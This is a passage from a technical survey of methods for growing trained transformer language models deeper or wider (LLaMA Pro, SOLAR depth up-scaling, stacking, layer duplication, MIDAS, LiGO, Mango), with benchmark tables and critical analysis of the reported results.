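output = c·Layer(x) + (1 − c)·x

The mask c starts at 0, so the larger network skips the new layer. c then rises to 1 on a fixed schedule, at which point the new layer is an ordinary transformer layer. The new layer's weights receive no gradient while c is exactly 0, but all of them do once c rises. The new layer can start from any weights, including random ones.

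Raising the mask changes the child's function even if the weights stay fixed. If the new layer is a plain copy of an old one, the child gradually becomes a network with duplicated layers, which computes a different function from the parent. With zeroed weights, only training changes the function.

| How the new layer starts | New weights with a gradient on the first step | The other new weights |
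|---|---|---|
| Identity matrix (Net2DeeperNet) | The whole matrix | None |
| Zeroed normalization in GPT-2 | Normalization scale and bias, and most other biases | Start on the second step |
| Zeroed normalization in Llama | Normalization before attention | Attention starts on the second step, the feed-forward layer never |
| Zeroed output tables | The output tables | Start on the second step |
| Duplicates that cancel | All weight tables | Normalization starts on the second step |
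| Zeros throughout | Output biases, if there are any | Never start |
| Mask at zero | None | Start when the mask rises |

A delay of one step hardly matters in a run of many thousands, so the practical question is whether a block can start learning at all. Raising the mask gradually seems to help. In a short test on a large BERT, Yao and colleagues measured a training loss of 3.36 when they switched the new parts on at once, 3.25 when they did so over 250 steps, and 3.23 over 500 steps or more. In their main run, the model averaged 83.2 on a language-understanding benchmark with masks and 82.2 without them, which is also what the same model scored when trained from scratch. These runs also used masks for widening, so the gain isn't due to depth alone.

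Shen and colleagues measured how much computation their depth operator saved in reaching the loss of a large GPT-2 trained from scratch. One doubling of depth saved 37% if they stopped the from-scratch model at 5,000 steps, 11% at 10,000 steps and 6% at 14,000. They recommend stopping at about 10,000 steps, where further training becomes inefficient. Growing in two doublings raised the saving at that point to 14.5%.

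### LLaMA Pro: new blocks for new skills

*LLaMA Pro* aimed mainly to teach a trained model new skills without damaging its old ones. The method divides the 32 blocks of Llama 2 7B into eight groups of four and places a copy of each group's top block directly above it, giving 40 blocks and 8.3 billion parameters. In each copy, it sets the output matrices of attention and of the feed-forward layer (W₃ in the latter) to zero. Gesmundo and Maile had already proved that this preserves the model's function exactly.

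Training then updated only the eight new blocks, keeping the 32 old ones frozen, on about 80 billion tokens of Python code and mathematical text. This took about 2,830 GPU-hours, or about a week on 16 GPUs.

The natural comparison is Code Llama, which Meta made from the same parent by training all the weights on 500 billion tokens:

| Score (%) | Llama 2 7B | LLaMA Pro | Code Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
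| Average of five general benchmarks | 58.3 | 58.6 | 46.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.5 | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| Python problems (HumanEval) | 13.1 | 28.7 | 33.5 |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 20.1 | 33.2 | 41.4 |

LLaMA Pro kept its parent's general scores and roughly doubled the parent's score on Python problems, though it remained behind Code Llama in programming. The two models differ in both how much they were trained and what was frozen, so the table can't show how much of the difference in their scores comes from freezing.

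An experiment with legal text is a fairer test because every method used the same training corpus. It also included LoRA, which freezes the parent's weights and trains small matrices of corrections alongside them.

| What was trained | General average | MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | Spotting unfair contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight new blocks, spread out | 56.7 | 41.7 | 75.1 |
| Eight new blocks, all at the top | 56.2 | 39.1 | 61.0 |
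| Eight new blocks, all at the bottom | 29.4 | 23.1 | 0.8 |
| All of the parent's weights | 55.0 | 41.1 | 70.6 |
| LoRA | 58.2 | 44.3 | 65.3 |

Spreading out the new blocks gave the best legal score of these methods, but the child scored about five points below its parent's 46.9 on MMLU, even though none of its old weights had changed. It did barely better than full fine-tuning. *LLaMA Pro*'s conclusion that the expanded models effectively preserved the parent's general abilities is therefore too generous here. The child with its new blocks at the bottom did no better than guessing on MMLU, although it too began with exactly its parent's function.

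Freezing the old blocks only partly protects the original model. An old block still computes the same function, but on a different input, because the new blocks below it have altered the residual stream. Freezing does make the change reversible, since deleting the eight new blocks restores Llama 2 exactly. That is no longer true once someone trains the old blocks again, as the developers did to make the chat version of LLaMA Pro.

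*LLaMA Pro* also compares the two models token by token. On general questions, the parent model ranked first 92.6% of the tokens that the code-trained child produced in the same context. It ranked another 6.8% second or third, and 0.7% lower. This comparison tests inherited behaviour more directly than a benchmark average does, and the agreement is strong. Still, the models disagree on about one token in fourteen, which is enough for most long answers to diverge at some point.

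### Aligning the neighbours

A new block can combine the blocks on either side of it instead of copying one old block. Cao, Wang and Aletras argue that simple averaging does this badly, because the fifth unit in one block may have the same function as the ninetieth unit in the next, and averaging units by position then mixes unrelated functions.

Their method, OT-DUS, first matches up the units. For each table of weights, it computes a cost Cₖⱼ, the distance between the weights of unit k in the lower block and those of unit j in the upper one. It then looks for a matching table T that minimizes

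Σ Tₖⱼ Cₖⱼ,

with every unit counting equally. This is an optimal transport problem, originally a way of finding the cheapest plan for moving goods between places. A unit's share can be split among several partners. The method rearranges the lower block's weights according to T, averages them with the upper block's, and finally zeroes the same two output tables as LLaMA Pro.

Cao and colleagues expanded Llama 3.1 8B from 32 blocks to 48 (11.5 billion parameters), put all the new blocks in the upper half, and trained only those on 1.5 billion tokens. The child averaged 68.84 on seven benchmarks, against 68.52 for the LLaMA Pro method. They also varied how the new blocks started, at this size and in a smaller model of 1.72 billion parameters:

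| Starting weights of the new blocks | 11.5 billion | 1.72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned average, zeroed outputs (OT-DUS) | 68.84 | 51.97 |
| Copy, zeroed outputs | 68.82 | 51.67 |
| Plain average, zeroed outputs | 68.62 | 51.20 |
| Random, zeroed outputs | 68.43 | 51.58 |
| Copy, outputs not zeroed | 68.59 | 50.13 |
| Plain average, outputs not zeroed | 68.44 | 51.59 |
| Random, outputs not zeroed | 67.11 | 51.39 |

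Alignment beat copying by 0.30 points at the smaller size but by only 0.02 at the larger size, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. Zeroing the outputs helped in every case except the plain average in the smaller model, where scores varied widely between runs.

Alignment and copying probably differ little because the units inside a copied block already fit together, and their order doesn't matter when the output table starts at zero and training has to set its entries anyway. Alignment is useful mainly for repairing the damage that averaging would do.

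In the larger model, the position of the blocks mattered more than their alignment. Putting the same aligned blocks in the lower half of the network reduced the average from 68.84 to 68.39 and lengthened training from about 12.9 hours to 14.9, because the error signal had to travel further down to reach them.

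## Duplicating trained layers: depth up-scaling

LLaMA Pro's new blocks are copies of trained blocks with their output tables set to zero. A developer can also leave those tables unchanged, so that the copies contribute fully from the start. The child then computes a different function from its parent, usually a worse one at first, and needs further training to recover. Stacking means copying the entire parent one or more times. Depth up-scaling usually means duplicating layers of a finished language model and then continuing its pretraining.

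### Stacking

Gong and colleagues introduced stacking in 2019 as a way to train BERT with less compute. They trained a shallow model, put a copy of its layers on top of the originals, and kept training the deeper model.

Du, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Stacking Your Transformers*, compared stacking with other growth operators on Llama-type language models. They sorted the operators by where the new weights come from: copies of the parent's weights, a learned mapping of them, zeros, or random numbers. They tested each source both for adding layers and for adding width. In every case, they took a parent with about 400 million parameters that had been trained on 10 billion tokens, grew it to 1.1 billion parameters, and trained the result on another 97.5 billion tokens. This took about as much computation in total as their baseline, which was training the larger network from scratch on 100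 billion tokens.

The table gives the change in training speed. A gain of 50% means the baseline needs 1.5 times as much computation to reach the same loss.

| Source of the new weights | Adding layers | Adding width |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | +49.1% | −0.7% |
| Learned mapping | +48.6% | −15.4% |
| Zeros | +46.6% | −17.9% |
| Random numbers | −25.7% | −13.8% |

Stacking came first in Du and colleagues' comparison, and its child averaged 52.8% on a set of benchmarks against 50.1% for the baseline. They call it the clear winner, but new layers that started with zeros, and so preserved the parent's function, did nearly as well. The choice between adding depth and adding width mattered much more, since no widening operator saved any training compute.

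That last result seems to contradict the large savings that Samragh and colleagues measured from widening, but their figures leave out the parents' long training. Du and colleagues used a parent trained on only 10 billion tokens and counted that training. Mallik and colleagues' study can't resolve the difference because it covered only widening and left depth to later work.

At the largest scale, Du and colleagues made a 7-billion-parameter model by stacking four copies of a parent with a quarter as many layers. It needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that a network trained from scratch reached after 300 billion, a saving of about 35%. Training the parent took only as much compute as training the larger model on 2.5 billion tokens. The gain was about as large at 3 billion parameters, so it did not appear to shrink as models grew.

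In such a stack, the parent's last layer feeds a copy of its first layer in three places. The damage hardly matters here because the parent has had little training and the child will train on hundreds of billions of tokens. When a developer starts from a finished model, the same kind of damage can undo more training.

### SOLAR and the seam

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, introduced the term "depth up-scaling". Working at the South Korean company Upstage, they started from Mistral 7B, an open base model with 32 layers. They made two copies of it, removed the last 8 layers from the first copy and the first 8 from the second, and put the second on top of the first. With n layers in the parent and m removed from each copy, the child has

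s = 2(n − m) = 2(32 − 8) = 48

layers, and in this case 10.7 billion parameters. Hobbyists had independently built an 11-billion-parameter version of Mistral in the same way.

| Layers of the child | Copied from the parent's layers | What feeds the lowest of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 1–8 | The token vectors, as in the parent |
| 9–24 | 9–24 | Layer 8, as in the parent |
| 25–40 | 9–24 | **Layer 24, where the parent had layer 8** |
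| 41–48 | 25–32 | A copy of layer 24, as in the parent |

The two copies join between the child's layers 24 and 25. Everywhere else, each layer still follows the one it followed in the parent. The result is the same as running the parent's middle 16 layers twice.

Let xₖ be the residual stream after the parent's layer k, and let F₉ be what layer 9 adds to it. In the parent, layer 9 turns x₈ into x₈ + F₉(x₈). Its second copy in the child receives x₂₄ and produces x₂₄ + F₉(x₂₄). To preserve the parent's function, the 16 repeated layers would have to add nothing in total, so that the copy of layer 25 still received x₂₄, but trained layers don't do that. For example, if one of them adds 1 to some entry of the stream when a sentence is in the past tense, the entry may hold 2 after the second copy, whereas the layers above were trained with a 1 there.

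Kim, Park and colleagues found that the new model at first performed worse than Mistral 7B but recovered quickly during continued pretraining. They attribute the quick recovery to a smaller "layer distance" at the seam, which is the difference between the two adjoining layers' positions in the parent model. Stacking two complete copies would connect layer 32 to layer 1, a distance of 31. Removing 8 layers from each copy connects layer 24 to layer 9, a distance of 15. The explanation is plausible, but they chose the number of layers to suit their hardware, not by comparing different layer distances.

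The transformer's structure gives further reasons to expect a recovery. The repeated layers add to the residual stream without erasing what the first 24 layers added, so most of the information the upper layers need is still present. The two copies of each layer also have separate weights after growth, so training can adapt the upper copy to its unfamiliar input while the lower copy keeps its original function.

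The following scores are percentages. The average covers six benchmarks, three of which the table shows.

| Model | Average | Knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60.97 | 64.16 | 37.83 | 42.15 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 66.04 | 65.48 | 55.50 | 45.04 |
| SOLAR 10.7B-Instruct | 74.20 | 66.21 | 64.75 | 71.43 |

The base version of SOLAR also scored slightly higher than the larger Qwen 14B. However, more than half of its gain over Mistral 7B came from school mathematics, and its knowledge score rose by only 1.3 points. Extra training on suitable text could have produced this pattern without extra layers. Separating the effect of the training from that of the layers would require giving Mistral 7B the same continued pretraining at its original size, but Kim, Park and colleagues compared SOLAR only with models that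 others had released.

They then post-trained SOLAR in two stages. For instruction tuning, they used questions with worked answers, including mathematics problems they had rephrased. For alignment tuning, they used a form of direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. They trained several versions and averaged the weights of some of them. The finished model outscored Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct, which has over four times as many parameters.

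Growth and continued pretraining together raised the TruthfulQA score by 3 points, and post-training raised it by another 26. Mistral 7B was a base model, so the Instruct version's behavior as an assistant comes largely from the training Upstage did after growing it.

### Choosing what to copy

Later developers tried to reduce the initial loss of performance caused by adding layers. *Babel* (2025), a report on a family of multilingual models, describes adding layers only in the second half of the network, because earlier studies had found the middle and back layers less sensitive to editing. Its developers compared several positions and ways of filling the new layers (copies, copies with noise, zeros) and favoured those that changed the parent model's scores least, while also considering the effect on further training.

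The Korean telecommunications company KT chose which layers to duplicate by measuring how much each one changed the direction of the residual stream, according to *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026). Its engineers first trained a 32-layer model with 8 billion parameters. For each layer, they then calculated the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after it, averaged over tokens. The similarity is 1 if the layer leaves the direction unchanged. For example, a layer that receives (10, 0) and adds (0, 1) has a similarity of 10/√101, or about 0.995. The similarity was close to 1 from layer 7 to layer 29, so the engineers duplicated layers in this range, bringing the model to 48 layers and 11.5 billion parameters.

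| Score (%) | Parent | Child before training | Child after 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 51.94 | 52.05 | 62.61 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 74.98 | 74.43 | 79.36 |
| Knowledge in Korean (KMMLU) | 29.36 | 29.60 | 47.67 |
| Korean language and culture (HAERAE) | 56.18 | 56.82 | 78.19 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.48 | 12.89 | 49.20 |

Before any further training, the larger model almost matched the smaller one it was built from, although nothing in the method guarantees this. A layer that barely changes the direction of the residual stream the first time it is applied will probably not change it much the second time. The match is weak evidence on KMMLU, where both models scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The one clear drop was in mathematics, where a model has to write out several steps and an early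 mistake can spoil the rest.

KT's selection rule favours layers that change the stream's direction least, and duplicating such a layer does little harm at first. But these layers may not be the most useful ones to have twice once training resumes. Testing this would require training a second child, with other layers duplicated, on the same 100 billion tokens.

SOLAR's recipe did not work smoothly with every parent model. In *JAI-1*, Rutherford, Karnjanaekarin and colleagues (2025) worked with a team from Upstage to enlarge Microsoft's Phi-3-medium from 40 layers to 64 for a Thai language model. They joined the parent's lowest 32 layers to its highest 32, and training was unstable early on, which it hadn't been with Llama-based models. They suspected no single cause. The jump at the seam was larger than SOLAR's, though, because layer 32 now fed a copy of layer 9, which was 23 layers earlier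 in the parent.

Their second design divided the parent into ten blocks of four layers. The first three and last three blocks appear once in the child, and the four in the middle appear two, three, three and two times. This breaks the parent's order in more places than SOLAR's single seam does, so they added skip connections. The d-th use of block n computes

Output(n, d) = Block(n)[x + α·Output(n − 1, latest)],

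where x comes from the layer directly below, Output(n − 1, latest) is the most recent output of the block that came before block n in the parent, and α sets how much of it to add. On the first use of a block, α is 0. A repeated block thus receives some of the input it learned to work with. Rutherford and colleagues say that internal evaluations showed steadier training, but they give no figures. They then converted the deeper network into a mixture of experts, which brought it to 75 billion parameters.

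Developers at the software company ServiceNow tried making Mistral-Nemo, a base model with 12 billion parameters, both deeper and wider. According to *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025), duplicating intermediate layers gave a lower starting loss than filling new layers with averages or maxima of old ones. Widening the feed-forward layers was "highly unstable" from the beginning, so they dropped it. The instability probably came from how they filled the new units rather than from widening itself, because Gesmundo and Maile's zero-padded version of the same expansion starts with exactly the parent's loss.

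The developers settled on 15 billion parameters and trained the deeper model on 100 billion tokens. It outscored Mistral-Nemo on 11 of 12 benchmarks and used less than a fifth of the computation they estimate training from scratch would take. During this run, its score in school mathematics rose from 75% to 85%, but its score on one set of harder problems fluctuated between 25% and 35% and ended slightly below where it began. Mistral-Nemo's original training data was not public, so the developers substituted an open corpus, which made up half of the training mixture, to help the model retain what it had already learned.

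Copying whole blocks adds many parameters, mostly because of their large feed-forward layers. In *MIDUS* (2025), Kim, Byun and colleagues replace the feed-forward layer of each inserted block with a memory layer, a large table of stored vectors from which the model retrieves a few for each token. The inserted block copies its attention weights from the trained block that follows it. Each attention head then uses its output as a query, compares it with its own set of keys, and retrieves the values whose keys match best.

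Comparing a query with a million keys for every token would be slow. The memory layer therefore splits the query in two and compares each half with its own list of 1,000 shorter keys. Each pairing of a key from one list with a key from the other points to a different entry, so 2,000 comparisons cover a million entries. The heads share one bank of compact values, and each head has a small table that turns those values into the head's output.

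The stored values start at zero, which preserves the parent's function just as zeroed output tables do. This version of depth up-scaling therefore returns to function preservation and no longer uses full-strength copies. Kim, Byun and colleagues report that it outperforms ordinary depth up-scaling on Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, while using fewer parameters and less memory.

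### Repeating layers without any training

Before continued pretraining, a model like SOLAR is its parent with some layers run twice. Some people have found that repeating layers can improve a model even without further training.

In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, David Noel Ng, posting as dnhkng (2026), describes duplicating a block of 7 middle layers in Qwen2-72B without changing any weights. The resulting model improved on every benchmark of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and took first place. Models derived from it still held the top four places in 2026. The choice of block was critical. Repeating a single layer or too few layers did nothing, and repeating too many made the model worse. Ng concluded that pretraining forms circuits of about 7 layers that work only as a whole, so duplicating a block helps if it contains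 a complete circuit.

Ng's later experiments on a newer model fit this explanation less well. For *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), Ng tested many ways to repeat layers in Qwen3.5-27B, using short tests of mathematics and emotional understanding. Repeating contiguous blocks in the middle again gave the most improvement for the added computation, but this time repeating layer 33 alone gave most of the benefit. With ten times as much added computation, the gain on the emotional test rose only from 0.0945 to 0.1009. Ng takes this as confirmation that a small core around layers 30 to 34 performs a complete reasoning operation. But since repeating one layer was enough, the result could equally mean that no complete circuit is necessary.

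Ng suspects that most of the remaining inefficiency comes from the junction where the model returns to an earlier layer, which is the same place as SOLAR's seam. Ng proposes fine-tuning only the layers around that junction to fix this. The repeated layers can also share weights with the originals, so that they take extra time to run but no extra memory for parameters.

Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, ran a more systematic test and found that duplication helped in a different location. They repeated one attention layer at a time in four Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters and measured the change on ten language tasks. Repeating a layer once in the first tenth of the network raised scores by 8.8% on average. This is a relative gain, so a score of 50 would become about 54. Repeating middle layers gave mixed results, and repeating late layers more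 often lowered scores. In checks on larger models, repeating the first layer raised scores by 8.4% for Pythia 6.9B and 6.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The gains from more repetition soon levelled off. On an odd-word-out task, the 160-million-parameter model improved by 7% with one extra pass through its first layer, 18% with two and 22% with four, with little further gain after that. Eyal and colleagues also trained a small module that mixes the outputs of the original and repeated layers in learned proportions. It gave almost all the weight to the repeated output for early layers and much less for deep ones. With this module, repetition never lowered a score.

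Their finding agrees with an older one about BERT. *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (2020) reports slightly better results from duplicating layers before fine-tuning, beginning with the lowest. Their finding conflicts with Ng's preference for duplicating the middle layers, and with SOLAR and JAI-1, whose makers duplicated none of the lowest layers. The experiments differ in model size, the length of the repeated block and the tests, so both sides could be right. Some of the ten tasks were also very small. The smallest has 39 questions, so one more correct answer adds 2.6 percentage points.

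Repeating layers does not reliably improve a model either. Before training, KT's child scored almost the same as its parent, despite having 16 more layers. Ng found good blocks by searching through many candidates, and such a search will always find some that do well by luck on the questions it uses. The leaderboard result for Qwen2-72B is less likely to be luck, because the improvement appeared on benchmarks other than Ng's short tests.

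### Growing from the middle

A network can also gain depth in small steps during its first training run. In MIDAS, a method Saunshi and colleagues proposed in 2024, training starts with a single block of a few layers. At intervals, the developer copies a block near the middle and inserts the copy directly after the original, until the network reaches its full depth. The developer also copies the optimizer's running averages for those layers.

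Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, tested this method and a variant of their own, LIDAS, with blocks of four layers. Suppose the network currently has eight:

- MIDAS copies the lower of the two blocks, giving 1 2 3 4, **1 2 3 4**, 5 6 7 8.
- LIDAS copies the four layers around the exact middle, giving 1 2 3 4 5 6, **3 4 5 6**, 7 8.

LIDAS has the same form as SOLAR's growth step, which also repeats a stretch centred on the middle. They trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters with each method, and others of the same sizes from scratch on the same amount of text. Growing took 23% less computation. The larger models compared as follows, with percentages everywhere except in the first row, where lower is better:

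| Test | From scratch | MIDAS | LIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on unseen text | 1.96 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| Questions answered from memory | 18.61 | 18.50 | 19.08 |
| Mathematics word problems | 13.75 | 16.07 | 18.59 |
| Simple reasoning tasks | 34.84 | 40.88 | 47.34 |

The grown models did about as well as the one trained from scratch on text prediction and factual recall, and better on reasoning tasks. The advantage was less consistent at 360 million parameters, where MIDAS scored below the baseline on the simple reasoning tasks (28.2 versus 30.1).

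Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UpLoop*, obtained a similar pattern by combining growth with the kind of repetition Ng used. They double a network's depth twice by copying layers, then finish its training with a middle block that runs more than once with the same weights. The shallow early stages save as much computation as the repeated block later adds, so the whole run uses the same computation and number of tokens as ordinary training. At 1.3 billion parameters, the average score over 22 tasks rose from 22.99 to 27.52. Accuracy on a variable-tracking task rose from 58.1% to 91.1%, while scores fell on three of the four tests of answering from memory. The finished model runs more slowly because the repeated block takes extra time for every token.

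Kapl and colleagues then examined their larger models to find where the difference in reasoning came from. In an ordinary transformer, layers in the second half often contribute little, which researchers call the "curse of depth". To measure how much each layer contributed, they trained a small adapter for each one that turns the residual stream at that point into a prediction, as though the network ended there. On a variable-tracking task, the model trained from scratch reached nearly its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also damaged the grown models' predictions more than those of the model trained from scratch.

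The grown models had also formed interchangeable blocks of layers. Kapl and colleagues swapped neighbouring stretches of layers and measured how much performance fell. Swapping single layers did little harm to any model, except near the input. As the stretches got longer, the model trained from scratch deteriorated quickly, and it did no better than chance after a swap of eight-layer stretches in the middle. The grown models lost relatively little with stretches of up to four layers and still performed above chance with eight.

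The order of layers inside a block did matter. Reversing four consecutive layers hurt the grown models much more than swapping blocks did, especially when the four layers spanned two blocks. Layers at the same position in different blocks played similar roles. For example, the attention layer's share of the residual stream was smallest in a block's first layer and largest in its last, while the third layer drew on the output of almost all earlier layers. This four-layer cycle comes from the size of the blocks the developers copied, not from the training objective.

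These networks grew in many small steps from a very shallow start. SOLAR was grown only once, from a model that had finished pretraining with 32 distinct layers, so it may not have the same interchangeable blocks. Any such structure would have to come from a single repetition of 16 layers.

The copying was still visible in the weights after 400 billion tokens of training. Kapl and colleagues compared the feed-forward weights of whole blocks and found cosine similarities close to zero throughout the model trained from scratch. In the grown models, the middle blocks resembled one another, in a pattern that depended on the growth rule. With LIDAS the pattern was symmetric around the centre, while with MIDAS the central block was more similar to the blocks before it than to those after it.

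## Learning the mapping from small weights to large ones

The growth operators described so far follow rules that people chose in advance, such as which units to copy or which layers to repeat. Wang, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training*, let gradient descent choose the rule instead. In their method, LiGO (short for "linear growth operator"), every weight of the child starts as a weighted sum of the parent's weights:

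vec(Θ_new) = M vec(Θ)

Θ is the parent's weights, Θ_new is the child's starting weights, and vec arranges the weight tables into a single column of numbers. M holds the coefficients of the sums. A training run of about 100 steps adjusts M while the parent's weights stay fixed. The developer then computes the child's weights once, discards M and trains the child as usual.

### Factoring the mapping

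An unrestricted M is far too large to train. Suppose the parent has 6 layers of width 512, the child has 12 layers of width 768, and each layer is a single square table of weights. The parent has 6 × 512² = 1,572,864 weights and the child has 12 × 768² = 7,077,888. M needs one coefficient for every pairing of a parent weight with a child weight, or about 1.1 × 10¹³ in total. A real transformer block has about twelve times as many weights as one square table, so M would need about 144 times as many coefficients.

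Wang and colleagues first split M into a width part, which widens each parent layer separately, and a depth part, which combines the widened layers into the child's layers. This helps only a little, because widening a single layer still takes 768² × 512² coefficients, or about 1.5 × 10¹¹.

The large reduction comes from a restriction on those coefficients. Let W[i, j] be the parent's weight from input j to output i, and let W′[p, q] be the child's weight from input q to output p. LiGO requires the coefficient that links the two to be a product of two numbers, B[p, i] and A[q, j]. One depends only on the outputs and the other only on the inputs. The child's weight is then

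W′[p, q] = Σᵢ Σⱼ B[p, i] W[i, j] A[q, j],

which in matrix notation is W′ = B W Aᵀ. The table of all products of an entry of A with an entry of B is called the Kronecker product, A ⊗ B, and the same result reads

(A ⊗ B) vec(W) = vec(B W Aᵀ).

The left side involves the huge table of coefficients, but a computer only needs to compute the right side, which uses two matrices of 768 × 512 = 393,216 entries each.

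For depth, LiGO uses a single number w[l, k] for each pair of a child layer l and a parent layer k:

W_new,l = Σₖ w[l, k] Bₖ Wₖ Aₖᵀ

With 12 child layers and 6 parent layers, that makes 72 numbers.

| Form of the mapping | Coefficients to learn |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| Width and depth separated | 9.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Two width matrices per parent layer, one number per pair of layers | 4.7 × 10⁶ |

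### Matrices that several tables share

In a transformer, the matrices A and B can't all be independent. If one table writes its output in a new arrangement, every table that reads this output has to expect the same arrangement. LiGO therefore uses the same matrix on both sides of each connection:

| Matrix | What it widens | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| B_emb | Residual stream | Every table that reads from the stream or writes to it, including the vocabulary table |
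| B_V | Values in attention | Outputs of the value table, inputs of attention's output table |
| B_fc1 | Inner feed-forward layer | Outputs of the first feed-forward table, inputs of the second |
| B_Q and B_K | Queries and keys | Outputs of the query and key tables |

Wang and colleagues also shared these five matrices across all layers, which worked well and reduced the number of parameters to learn. For the sizes above, with complete transformer blocks, the mapping then has about 7.9 million learned parameters. Most of them are in B_fc1, because the inner feed-forward layer is four times as wide as the stream.

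A child made this way has no exact copies of the parent's parts unless training produces them. Each of its attention heads can blend rows from all the parent's heads, and each of its layers can blend all the parent's layers. Cao, Wang and Aletras's objection to averaging layers by position applies here too. LiGO could align matching units before blending if each layer had its own matrices, but sharing the matrices across layers prevents this. Training can still avoid a harmful blend by giving nearly all the weight to one layer.

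### Copying and stacking as special cases

Stacking is the case where A and B are identity matrices and the depth numbers are all 0 or 1. For two stacked copies of a two-layer parent, the rows of w are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the third layer equals the first and the fourth equals the second.

Net2WiderNet's duplication of units is also a special case. In the earlier example, two hidden units had incoming weights (1, −1) and (2, 1) and outgoing weights 3 and 4. B duplicates the second unit with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), giving the incoming weights (1, −1), (2, 1) and (2, 1). For the next table, A has the rows (1, 0), (0, ½) and (0, ½), giving the outgoing weights 3, 2 and 2.

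Wang and colleagues prove this for the general form, where A and B are free. The version for transformers uses B_fc1 both to create the inner feed-forward units and to read from them, so it cannot halve only the outgoing weights. It can instead multiply both the incoming and outgoing weights by 1/√2. With ReLU the result is still exact, because each copy then contributes (5/√2) × (4/√2) = 10, as before. BERT and GPT-2 use GELU, a smoother function, and dividing its input by √2 does not divide its output by √2, so in those models the shared matrices can only approximate this way of copying.

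### What the learning step optimizes

The 100 steps look for the M that minimizes

E[L(x; MΘ)],

the child's average training loss on examples x from the training data. The parent's outputs don't appear in the formula. Even if some M reproduced the parent exactly, training would prefer any other M that predicted the data better.

This step therefore preserves the parent's behaviour only to the extent that the behaviour lowers the loss, or that 100 steps are too few to disturb it. At BERT's usual batch size, 100 steps cover about 3.3 million tokens, all from Wikipedia, so the training does nothing to preserve dispositions that Wikipedia never displays. The blending could damage those dispositions or leave them intact. Wang and colleagues tested only accuracy, loss and benchmark scores, so their results don't show which happens.

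Their results do show that abilities carry over. A BERT child fine-tuned immediately after the 100 steps averaged 81.0 on a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 80.4 for its parent fine-tuned in the same way. When the child had ordinary pretraining before fine-tuning, it averaged 82.6. In the vision experiment, the child classified 72% of ImageNet's test images correctly before its ordinary training began. A network that had inherited nothing from its parent would score much lower, but the parent, DeiT-S, normally scores about 80%, so the child had lost some of its parent's function.

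An objective can ask for the parent's outputs directly. In an older method called knowledge inheritance, the larger network learns partly from the smaller one's answers. *LEMON*, which used it as a baseline, gives the loss as

(1 − α) × (error on the correct answers) + α × (disagreement with the smaller network),

with α falling from 0.5 to 0 during training. Wang and colleagues found that this took 5.7% more computation than training BERT-Base from scratch, because the smaller network has to process the examples too. Adding the second term only to the 100 steps that train M would cost very little, but they did not try it.

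### Savings from LiGO

All the experiments used 100 steps to learn M. The table gives the computation saved in matching the performance of the same network trained from scratch.

| Parent | Child | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Small (6 layers, width 512) | BERT-Base (12 layers, width 768) | 44.7% |
| BERT-Small | BERT-Large | 30.3% |
| BERT-Base | BERT-Large | 45.2% |
| RoBERTa-Small (6 layers, width 512) | RoBERTa-Base (12 layers, width 768) | 47.2% |
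| GPT2-Base (12 layers, width 768) | GPT2-Medium (24 layers, width 1,024) | 22.5% |
| DeiT-S (12 layers, width 384) | DeiT-B (12 layers, width 768) | 55.4% |
| CaiT-XS | CaiT-S | 52.6% |

RoBERTa is a version of BERT with a different training recipe, and DeiT and CaiT are vision transformers. In a shorter trial, Wang and colleagues grew GPT2-Medium to 1.5 billion parameters, the largest model they tried, and saved about 39% in reaching the loss that a model of that size reached after 15,000 steps of training from scratch.

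On BERT-Base, progressive stacking saved 34.1% and bert2BERT 29.0%. LiGO also did best when the child gained only layers (51.7% saved) or only width (41.6%). Training M for longer didn't help. The saving was 44.2% with 1,000 steps and fell to 38.9% with 10,000, because the extra steps used more compute and the child learned hardly any faster.

These figures include the compute used to learn M but not the compute used to train the parent. The BERT-Small parent had trained for 220,000 steps, which took roughly an eighth of the compute needed to train BERT-Base from scratch, judging by the sizes of the two networks without their vocabulary tables. Counting it would reduce the saving from 45% to about 32%. Wang and colleagues also grew a BERT-Small that had trained for only 50,000 steps, which saved 35.2%, or again about 32% after counting the parent's training. A developer who has to train the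 parent specially would therefore gain little by training it for 220,000 steps instead of 50,000.

### Mango: every old weight in every new one

LiGO computes the child's query tables only from the parent's query tables, its key tables only from the parent's key tables, and so on. Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reusing Pretrained Models by Multi-linear Operators for Efficient Training* that this ignores similarities between different kinds of weights. Their operator, Mango, lets every weight of the child depend on every weight of the parent.

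They arrange the parent's weights in a four-way array, indexed by kind of table, input, output and layer. A complete mapping between two such arrays is the unrestricted M again, so they build it from four small arrays, one for each index. In the simplest version, each coefficient is a product of four numbers:

S_B[kind, kind′] · S_I[input, input′] · S_O[output, output′] · S_L[layer, layer′]

More elaborate versions add up several such products, and the "rank" R sets how many. For a parent of width D₁ with L₁ layers and a child of width D₂ with L₂ layers, the mapping has

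2R·D₁D₂ + R²(B₁B₂ + L₁L₂)

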